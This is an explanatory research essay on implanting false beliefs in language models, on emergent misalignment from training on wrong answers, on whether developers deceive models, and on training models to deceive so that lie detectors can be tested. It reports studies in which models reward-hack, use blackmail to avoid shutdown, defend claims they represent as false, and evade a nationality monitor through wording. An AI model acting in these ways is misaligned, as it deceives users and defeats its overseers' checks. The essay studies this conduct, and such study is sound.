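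Training on false documents can also have the unwanted effect of making models worse at telling real things from made-up ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested models on 24 real things, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy River, and 24 that they had made up, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. They asked whether each was "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities of those two words. Their score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the made-up ones, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938, while models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.620.

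The fall came entirely from the invented things. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343 for invented things such as orrenite, but only from 0.946 to 0.963 for real things such as olivine. The models had become more willing to accept invented things, presumably because they had just read thousands of confidently written documents about things that don't exist. They did much better on famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and the model trained on thousands of facts in its prompt kept a score of 0.842.

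This damage is a loss of accuracy and doesn't suggest that the models became less honest. But a developer who removes one false recipe from a model's beliefs may not have repaired everything the recipes changed. Probes on the small Llama models also separated plain truths from plain falsehoods less clearly after training on false documents. Training on mathematics problems had an effect of about the same size, though, so the false content may not have been the cause.

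Sometimes an implanted belief has too little effect. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, describes models that recalled an implanted fact when asked but did not use it in a task where it mattered. The researchers got better results by leaving out the web pages and the marker and by writing documents closer to the task. In some experiments they put the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents. These steps make the fact more useful for a particular experiment, but they make success in that experiment weaker evidence of a general belief. The training also made one model, gpt-oss-120b, trail off into gibberish in 2 to 10% of its replies.

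### A belief that did not protect the model

Jose and Stastny posed a more serious challenge in *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026). They wanted an implanted belief to control what a model would learn from later training. Models that learn reward hacking on programming tasks can go on to behave badly in unrelated situations, an example of emergent misalignment. Developers can prevent much of this by stating in the training prompts that such hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it is less likely to generalise to other misconduct. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting the same message beforehand would protect the model in training that the developer doesn't control.

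Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix flaws. The finetuned model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described hacking favourably, applied that view in related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged its own hacking more kindly than the original model did.

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into the code. Afterward, the researchers scored each model's misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law.

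The belief didn't help, since hacking models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for hacking models that weren't trained on them. Models trained with prompts that described hacking as acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association but has trouble overriding an old one. They supported this with a second set of about 19,000 documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The original model did not strongly associate the two. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons more often. In the first experiment, the documents had to override a link between cheating and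 bad character that the model had presumably learned in pre-training.

There are two ways to interpret the first experiment. Perhaps the model never believed that hacking was acceptable and had only learned to express approval. Or perhaps it did believe this, but what a model learns from a reward depends more on old associations than on the beliefs it would state or use in reasoning. Similarly, a person can sincerely believe that flying is safe and still come away from a bumpy flight more afraid of flying.

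When Jose and Stastny added the message to the training prompt of the model already trained on the documents, misalignment fell, although one version of the prompt worked unreliably. This favours the first interpretation, because the prompt should have added little if the model had fully learned the message. On the other hand, "reward hacking is acceptable" is a judgement about conduct, and a model may represent such judgements differently from facts about ovens. The documents also made the model somewhat more misaligned on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and more training on documents might have worked better.

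The result limits what researchers can infer from Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief, because a model can pass them and still respond to further training as if it lacked the belief. A researcher who relies on an implanted belief to shape later learning needs to test directly whether it does.

### Whether the model is sincere

Belief is the best explanation when a model uses 450°F in tasks that never mention baking temperatures, keeps the figure when challenged, relies on it in its private reasoning and shows no internal sign of rejecting it. Its training also gave it no reason to say anything else. If it tells a user to bake at 450°F, it is making an honest mistake. This conclusion applies much better to plausible claims than to egregious ones, and the model with two views of gravity is sincere in some contexts at most.

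Several findings could overturn the conclusion that a particular model is sincere. The most direct would be that the model used the correct temperature, 350°F, when nobody was checking, for instance by setting a real oven to it while telling users the wrong one. A falsity signal specific to the implanted claim would also count against sincerity, especially if it became stronger just as the model asserted the claim.

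A harder test would be to implant 100 false facts, train the model to identify 50 of them as false, and see whether it could then identify the rest. If it could, that would show the model had kept some information that distinguished the implanted facts from its other knowledge. The adversarial probes suggest that this information often exists. Its existence wouldn't by itself prove that the model was insincere, because the model might never have used the information before the extra training.

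The model might also be pretending. Slocum and colleagues found that their adversarial probe had picked up features associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted facts a little like suppositions. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* tests outright pretence by instructing a model to pretend that honey spoils, which is false. That model scored 100% on all four measures from an early study of synthetic document finetuning, well above a model trained on 10,000 documents. Two additional system prompts meant to expose shallow belief barely lowered its score.

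Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction to pretend, using their own claims. The instructed model also did well on direct questions, but it did poorly when they told it to scrutinise its beliefs, whereas the finetuned models mostly passed. The finetuned models had no instruction to pretend, and their training documents contained no examples of pretending. A model could still have learned to treat the documents as fiction, but that explanation needs some evidence, such as the model no longer pretending when something is at stake.

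Attempts to create such stakes have had unclear results. The honey experiment's author also trained a model on documents claiming that bleach was a good sports drink, then asked it questions as a user who planned to drink some undiluted. The author expected only the finetuned model to go along with the plan, but the results didn't match. One reader suggested that the model had not learned the claim well. Another model, R1, gave harmful answers while reasoning openly that its situation was fictional.

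### Whether the trainer is lying to the model

If the model is sincere, any dishonesty must come from whoever chose the documents. When researchers at Anthropic presented this method in April 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit called it a bad idea. He argued that it would set developers and models against each other, make models "more paranoid and distressed", and produce brittle beliefs. He pointed out that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it on suitable occasions without necessarily believing it.

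Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, thought the comparison with *Pravda* was weak because the model reads documents that look like web pages and then uses their content in conversation, rather than being trained to recite it. Even when the researchers told a model about the technique and asked what was actually true, it gave the implanted answers. Kulveit replied that developers have also trained models to make dubious statements about themselves, such as "I have no self-awareness", and that careful questioning can sometimes lead models to doubt them. Later evidence shows that plausible claims are more robust than Kulveit's comparison suggests, but the results for egregious claims are often much as he predicted.

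His objection about honesty applies whether or not the beliefs last. Pre-training text inevitably contains lies, spam and propaganda, and users lie to models too. He thinks finetuning is different because the developer selects the material to guide the model, which makes it one of the closest things a model has to direct instruction from someone it should be able to trust. Using it to plant falsehoods therefore violates an implicit contract, in his view.

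By the definitions set out earlier, the developer deceives the model, if what it learns counts as belief, but probably doesn't lie to it. The experiments on credibility also suggest that the model isn't relying on trust in a source, since changing the supposed source hardly mattered. "Lying" would fit better if the developer trained the model on messages in the developer's own name. But Kulveit's argument still applies if the developer deceives the model without lying to it. A person whose employer had secretly replaced the reference books in their office with false ones would have good reason to complain, even if the employer had never told them anything false.

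Marks agreed that the first two of Kulveit's concerns applied to models released to the public, and he recommended telling such models that developers had used the technique. He compared this to a virology professor announcing on the first day that the course will contain some false information to hinder any student who wants to build a weapon. He thought most people would not feel badly wronged by this or stop trusting the professor on other subjects. Kulveit still worried that telling a model that its most trusted source of information sometimes contains lies might teach it to doubt everything from that source.

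The comparison with the professor is too favourable, because students can choose another course and know which subject the warning covers. A model can't choose its training, but a developer can tell it which subjects are affected. In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes telling models that some of what they have read on certain topics is false, without saying which parts. This would leave the models uncertain, and he would no longer call it deception. He expects the uncertainty to preserve most of the benefit.

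Developers also have a practical reason to be honest with AI systems, because they may one day want to make agreements with them, such as offering a model something in return for revealing that it has been misbehaving. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* warns that a model might reasonably doubt such an offer, because developers control so much of what it sees and believes. In his essay for Redwood Research, Finnveden suggests that companies choose a string of text and promise always to be honest when it appears, except in pre-training. They would also have to promise never to deceive models about what the string is, since a company that can implant beliefs could make a model believe in the wrong string.

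*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* accepts that better methods of implanting beliefs make agreements with models harder, but still favours developing such methods. The author argues that a developer who had these methods could use them to convince a model that nobody did, so restraint would not earn the model's trust anyway. This shows that restraint can't prove a developer trustworthy, but restraint may still have value, because a known history of deceiving models gives them another reason for suspicion. The author is also uneasy that models might deserve moral consideration, in which case informed consent would matter for its own sake.

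Marks distinguished public models from research models. Researchers already tell models false things in the laboratory, such as that a user needs help with a sum to rob a bank, and fewer copies of a research model exist. Kulveit pointed out that a good test must resemble real use. A model in real use might therefore suspect it was being tested, and distrust learned in one setting could carry over to the other. Marks said he was uncertain about this.

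The harm from disclosure depends on the purpose of the training. Researchers have used false documents to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. A warning like the professor's does little harm in this case, since someone who knows that a recipe for a weapon may be wrong still doesn't have a working recipe. Researchers have also built model organisms, which are models with deliberate faults, to test whether auditors can detect the faults. These models never have to be released to the public, and researchers could tell them the truth afterwards.

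Disclosure is hardest when the false belief is about the test itself, because a model can't go on believing that no test is under way once it is told that its beliefs about tests may be false. The benefit of the false belief is also least certain in this case so far. Sutradhar and Roger gave their 27-billion-parameter model a scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model rarely remarked that the scenario might be a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. It used blackmail in 13 of 120 trials with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the marked part of its prompt included a statement that the situation was real. That difference could be due to chance.

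## What false answers in the assistant's own voice teach

Synthetic documents attribute a false claim to invented journalists and textbook writers. A developer can instead finetune a model on questions paired with false answers, so that the assistant itself states the falsehood. Each answer is then evidence about both the world and the assistant. If the assistant says that cakes bake at 450°F, the model could come to believe it, or it could learn to be dishonest by inferring that the assistant is a character who guesses or lies.

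### What a false answer suggests about the speaker

An invented example shows how the two conclusions compete. A listener hears a stranger answer yes-or-no questions. At first she thinks there is a 0.90 chance that he is informed and honest, a 0.08 chance that he guesses at random, and a 0.02 chance that he knows the answers and always lies. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise these numbers:

P(speaker | claim) = P(speaker) × P(claim | speaker) / P(claim).

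She multiplies the probability of each kind of speaker by the chance that such a speaker would have made the claim, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose the stranger falsely says that a local bakery opened before 1990, a claim to which the listener had given a probability of 0.3. An honest speaker would say it only if it were true (0.3), a guesser would say it half the time (0.5), and a liar would say it only if it were false (0.7). Multiplying these by the listener's prior probability for each kind of speaker gives 0.27, 0.04 and 0.014, which add up to 0.324. The claim is true in every honest case and in three-tenths of the guessing cases, so the listener should now give it a probability of (0.27 + 0.012)/0.324, or about 0.87. The chance that the stranger is a liar has risen only to 0.04, so she has gained a false belief and has little reason to be suspicious.

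Suppose instead that he says cakes bake at 450°F, which she had given a probability of only 0.001. An honest speaker would almost never say this, so she suspects the other two.

| | Before | After one claim with prior 0.3 | After one claim with prior 0.001 | After ten claims with prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Guessing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.004 |
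| Lying | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.996 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.3 or 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.015 | almost 0 for each |

After one such claim, guessing is still the most likely explanation. Ten such claims almost rule it out, because a guesser would get ten yes-or-no questions wrong only once in 1,024 attempts. Of these three speakers, only one who knows the answers could always be wrong.

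That reasoning is weaker when a question has many possible answers, as most questions in finetuning sets do. With five options, a guesser is wrong 80% of the time and gets ten in a row wrong about 11% of the time, so after ten false answers the probability that the speaker is a liar is only about 0.70. With countless options, a guesser is wrong nearly as often as a liar, and the probability falls to about 0.2. We can still infer from the answers that the speaker is not both informed and honest, but we can no longer infer that he knows the truth.

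The example also leaves out anyone who is sincerely and systematically wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann describe an uncle whose share tips always fail, though he believes every one of them. Suppose the listener moves 0.01 of her probability from the honest speaker to someone who holds a mistaken theory that implies all ten claims. After hearing the claims, she should give the theorist a probability of 0.33 and the liar 0.66. If the questions are open-ended, she should give the theorist a much higher probability, because a liar has many falsehoods to choose from and no particular reason to choose ones that fit together. For example, a cook who gives every temperature exactly 100 degrees too high probably has a faulty thermometer.

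Language models sometimes conclude, more charitably, that the speaker sincerely believes the false statements. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was finetuned on archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states. The names suggested a speaker from the 19th century, who would have believed this. Wrong answers to medical questions, by contrast, suggest that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the comparison predicts that scattered false answers that the model firmly disbelieves should change the assistant's character, while plausible or coherent ones should mostly change its beliefs.

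### The same answers with an innocent reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. They finetuned models on coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, though the user hadn't asked for flaws and the assistant gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finetuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

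In a control from the original study, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were identical, their content alone cannot explain the difference. The new requests changed what sort of assistant would give those answers.

Later tests found misalignment in the control as well. Dubiński and colleagues added a note to the usual test questions saying that the user was preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only". GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note, compared with almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the innocent reason seems to have confined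 the misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data, without removing it.

### Wrong advice and wrong sums

Experiments with wrong answers test the effect of false content more directly than experiments with insecure code, which is not a false statement. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Finetuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but finetuning on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

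Obvious errors did slightly less damage on average than subtle ones, though they should have done more if disbelief were all that mattered. One reason may be that a listener can also conclude that the speaker is joking. Many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, and someone who wants to be believed would choose something less absurd. Models trained on the obvious errors did give more satirical and absurd replies. The grading treated such replies as incoherent, and the researchers resampled them, which may have lowered these models' misalignment scores.

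Whether the model itself would notice an error also matters. GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors on request, so it could presumably recognise many of them as errors. A technical answer that would mislead a patient but not the model sounds more like a competent, malicious adviser than a joker.

Wang and colleagues found features for some of these characters inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the finetuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others concern sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model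 had already learned such characters in pre-training, and that finetuning strengthened them because they make wrong answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results, although the model never saw a wrong answer written by someone else. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned and sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought.

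Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and finetuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, it gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. The health advice makes more sense as new evidence about the assistant, since it contains no information about secure programming and so can hardly have corrected the model's beliefs about code.

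Bad advice is harmful as well as false, so a model trained on it might learn from the harm alone. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Knowingly Wrong* by using harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest answer was Madrid, and the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

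Qwen3.6-27B was then finetuned on each level separately. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model had rejected the training answers, the more misaligned the finetuned model became, with a correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so a loss of ability does not explain the result.

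This is better evidence for the role of disbelief than OpenAI's comparison, because the researchers measured the model's own view of the answers and used five levels instead of two. But an answer about a tower floating in the sea is nonsensical as well as false. The worst answers may have taught the model to be wild, which may account for some of the misalignment.

After the training, the models gave wrong answers to new questions in the same subject. But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the models still gave the correct option a higher probability. This suggests that they had learned to say things they didn't believe. Results from a truth probe make that conclusion less certain, because the worse the training answers were, the less clearly the probe separated answers of that kind from the truth. The models may also have favored the correct option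 because training on written answers doesn't carry over to choosing a letter.

Other experiments show that falsity is only part of what drives the effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each of OpenAI's bad answers pushed a model towards harmful replies, then retrained the model without some of them. A model trained on all the bad career advice was misaligned about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the answers lowered this to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential answers differed between models, which fits the idea that an answer's effect depends on what the model already represents as true.

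However, Paulo and colleagues also found that an example's training loss, which measures how improbable its wording was under the model, was little guide to its influence. Loss is a crude measure of disbelief because it reflects an answer's style as well as its claims, but improbability alone does not seem to explain the effect. Another factor is the format of the prompts, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes changing while keeping their content the same. The paper concludes that format alone can largely determine how well such training misaligns a model.

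### One false fact, told in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested whether a coherent falsehood does less damage, as the example of the mistaken theorist suggests it should. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already believed, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and wrote two sets of false answers about each.

For the *instructed* set, they told the model writing the answers to be incorrect about the topic, to base its errors on a particular false claim (that Remain had won by 52% to 48%) and never to admit that the claim was false. For the *immersive* set, they described a world in which Remain had won, described what followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They deleted these instructions before finetuning, so the new model was trained only on the questions and answers.

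The immersive answers caused less misalignment than the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts. They also mostly changed what the model represented as true, so that the truth probe scored the false claim above the real fact. With the instructed answers, the real fact more often kept the higher score. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, the further the probe scored the real fact above the false claim, the more misaligned the model tended to be (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). The same false claim can therefore change a model's beliefs or make the model more misaligned, depending on how the answers present it.

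Developers would find this difference hard to spot in advance. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of each false dataset. A method that compares the model's activations with known character traits detected the falsehoods but did not show which of the two sets would do more harm. This matters to developers who update a model with new facts, because a true update can contradict what the model has learned as sharply as a lie can.

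The result comes from 12 facts and one finetuning method, and the two sets of answers differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting program could tell them apart. Coherence may therefore not be the only cause. The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the probe had the most trouble separating the trained answers from the truth in the models that became most misaligned. In the second, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe still separated them well. The case that these models disbelieve their own answers would be stronger if both measures of belief agreed.

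### From wrong answers to lies

A model that recommends robbing a bank is misaligned, but it hasn't necessarily lied. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for dishonesty more directly with the MASK benchmark. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. On MASK's questions about providing facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 after training on wrong advice and 55.1 after training on correct advice.

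Because MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own neutral answers, learning wrong facts can't by itself explain these falls in honesty. Training on wrong sums seems to have made Llama more willing to contradict itself about quite different subjects. The exception was requests for disinformation, where the model trained on wrong mathematics did not become less honest.

Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions and replies. When the wrong answers made up 1% of the mixture, training on it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% of its original value and Llama's by 8%.

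It isn't obvious why 1% should be enough. Unlike the liar in the invented example, who is never right, a speaker who is right 99 times out of 100 could be either an occasional liar or an honest person who sometimes makes mistakes. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues needed far more bad data to produce misalignment, about 25% for health advice and 75% for insecure code. But they were looking for malice or illegal advice, and a model might start to lie under pressure well before it recommends crimes. They also saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in their tests.

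Results on Hu and colleagues' second benchmark, DeceptionBench, give more reason for caution about the effect of small amounts of bad data. The benchmark counts a model as deceptive when its reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief. Llama was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after ordinary finetuning, 21.1% when 5% of the training mixture was bad, and 30.6% when 30% was bad. It is also unclear whether subtle or severe errors are worse, since severe errors led to more deception when the training data was mathematics or medicine, but subtle errors led to more when it was code.

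### Whether these models lie or hold false beliefs

Asking the misaligned models about themselves gives inconsistent results. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the self-descriptions of GPT-4.1 models misaligned by trivia or code data tracked how harmful the models were. But Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, finetuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and found that some of the models produced harmful output while identifying as aligned systems. Such a model might be lying or mistaken about itself, and its self-description is not enough to tell which.

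In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared both the activations and the behaviour of emergently misaligned models with those of models that had learned to speak as people from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a Victorian spiritualist. For each of 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

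They taught models these characters in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts. A stronger method was to finetune a separate model for each character on 300 questions answered in the character's voice. The most thorough was Open Character Training, which starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, then finetunes it on the character's self-reflections. To produce emergent misalignment, they finetuned models on bad medical advice.

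The researchers then used truth probes to score false statements before and after training. They set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also wrote a false claim as the model's own answer and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The main results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

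| Training | Rise in truth-probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuning on three hundred false or dated in-character answers, given in the assistant's own voice, changed how the models spoke without much changing what they represented as true. The models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time but did not seem to adopt the character's beliefs. When challenged, they often took back the false claim while still speaking as the character. They weren't simply giving in to every challenge, because when the challenged statement was true and the character would have accepted it, they defended it 65% of the time.

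Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect than training on a character, and a larger amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the set of bad medical advice. The character model's probe score rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for a misaligned model in the same test. The character model defended its claims 3% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 46% of the time.

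Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview, but their detailed results support a narrower conclusion. The rise of 0.28 is an average over only two kinds of falsehood, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. For false statements about ordinary facts, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", Llama's score rose by only 0.01. The 56% and 82% figures, by contrast, cover all 13 kinds of statement tested, and the misaligned models also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates.

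On ordinary facts, the model defended statements that it still seemed to represent as false. That looks more like lying than like a false belief, although the model had not chosen to make the claims. Llama also defended false statements more often than true ones (56% against 35%), whereas the original models did the reverse. Someone who sincerely held false beliefs should defend their true beliefs at least as readily. Among the misaligned model's statements of any one kind, a higher probe score did not make it more likely to defend a statement, although it did for the historical characters.

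The results about atrocities are harder to interpret. Medical advice contains no claims about the Holocaust, so the model can't have learned to deny it from the content of its training answers. A Qwen model trained on insecure code showed a similar but smaller shift. The inference about the speaker could explain these results. If training on bad advice makes a model more like the malicious characters in its pre-training text, the model may also take on their beliefs, and some people who deny atrocities believe what they say. The model trained on archaic bird names seems to have picked up its claim that the United States has 38 states in the same way.

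As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may be tracking likelihood instead of belief, since a malicious character is more likely to praise a dictator. To check that changes in the probe itself had not caused the rise, they scored the misaligned models with a probe fitted to the original model, and the rise became larger. But that check can't separate belief from likelihood. Even if the probes do track belief, a rise of 0.28 covers little more than a quarter of the distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth.

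Whether a misaligned model believes its false answers therefore depends on the claim. When it contradicts ordinary facts, it is better described as knowingly saying something false, but when it denies atrocities, it may have partly come to believe what it says. In both cases, the false answers had effects far beyond their subject, and a developer could not undo those effects by correcting the answers one at a time.

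### True answers that the model cannot know

Training can also teach a model to assert things without believing them even when every answer is true. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this problem in a 2023 talk. If a person writes a correct answer that depends on a fact the model doesn't know, training on that answer teaches the model to state details confidently without any basis. Conversely, training a model to say "I don't know" when it does know teaches it to withhold information.

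Bayes' rule helps explain how this differs from training on falsehoods. Suppose the stranger names the birthday of someone the listener has never heard of, and she considers all 365 days equally likely. An informed, honest speaker and a guesser would each name that day with probability 1/365. So would a liar, because he avoids only the true date and she doesn't know which date that is. Hearing the date therefore doesn't change her estimate of which kind of speaker he is, and if she trusts him she has a new true belief. A claim can be very improbable beforehand without suggesting dishonesty, as long as it doesn't contradict anything the listener is confident about.

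She runs into trouble when she tries to imitate him. He answered because he knew, but if she learns only to answer questions about birthdays with a confident date, she will give dates for people she knows nothing about. A model like this resembles the drilled model, except that its habit covers a whole class of questions. This predicts that the model will guess more but not become malicious. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not tested that prediction, because they excluded events after the end of the model's training data, about which it had no beliefs to contradict.

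In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested what happens when models are trained on unfamiliar facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises their results: models learned new facts more slowly than facts that fitted what they already knew, and learning the new ones could make them hallucinate more about things they already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern. During the first one or two passes through a mixture of known and unknown facts, the model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Without the unknown facts in the mixture, accuracy stayed level.

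The new facts seem to have interfered with old ones, which is a loss of accuracy rather than honesty. A habit of guessing does not fully explain the fall, because a model that only guessed about unfamiliar things would still get familiar ones right. Other work also points to a learned habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which finetuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from their training, and research in which newly learned answers became more likely even where they were irrelevant. Its own remedy, which reduces hallucination, is to add a small number of already known facts late in training.

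*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that familiarity matters separately from truth. The researchers finetuned three small models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They trained some versions of each model on Wikipedia text and others on text the model had written itself. For some of the self-written text, they removed claims that Wikipedia didn't support. For the rest, they kept only claims that a probe of the model's activations scored as true.

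The third method gave the most accurate models, even though its training text contained more errors than the text checked against Wikipedia. For biographies by Mistral-7B, 55% of claims were correct after training on Wikipedia, 70% after training on its own text checked against Wikipedia, and 77% after training on its own text filtered by the probe. For plot summaries by Llama-2-7B, training on Wikipedia lowered the share of correct claims from 47% to 26%, although the summaries also became much shorter. Training on text filtered by the probe instead raised the share to 59%.

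Newman and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia text made the models more likely to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. Consistent with this, filtering by the probe instead of by Wikipedia generally helped most with subjects that rarely appear in a large sample of web text. But part of the gain may come from more cautious claims. In a sample where the two filters disagreed, the claims that passed only the probe filter tended to be less detailed, and vaguer claims are easier to get right.

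## What training a model to deceive produces

Researchers who build lie detectors need lies to test them on, so they sometimes train models to lie. They want something like the concealing model, but the same training could produce something closer to the document-trained model or the drilled one. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model finetuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that it isn't. If the training changed its belief, the model is sincere. If the training only taught it a fixed reply to a question, it may have no sense of saying anything false.

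### From stick insects to poker players

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sorts deceptive behaviour into levels, adapting a framework that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. A stick insect's deception is *passive*, because its body tricks predators whatever it does. An opossum that plays dead shows *conditioned* deception, an instinctive response to a threat. Conditioned deception can also be learned, as when a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out and plays, having learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs shows *complex* deception. He bets to make his opponent think he has a strong hand, and he would bet differently if he expected the opponent to see through the bluff.

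The signalling accounts of deception could cover all of these cases, but the traditional definition fits only the poker player. Of the four oven models, the drilled model deceives at most in the way the opossum does, while the concealing model resembles the poker player when it steers users away from questions that would reveal what it is hiding.

An observer can test whether a misleading signal is a habit or an attempt to deceive by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical is probably acting from habit. If a language model gives a false answer about a recipe, a researcher can rewrite the prompt so that the user already has a cookbook open at the right page. A model trying to mislead the user should then change its approach, whereas a model with a fixed response should repeat it.

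Even rewarding a model for getting something past an observer may teach it only a reflex. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy of it read the summaries and made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to pass on the information secretly, or it might only have learned to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation, because the task was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to tell which is right.

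A detector that works on reflexive deception may not work on planned deception, because the two could have little in common inside the model.

### Wrong answers on cue

One simple way to train a model to say false things is to tie them to a cue. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model finetuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. They group this model with the opossum and the dog because it is probably producing a trained response to a name, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

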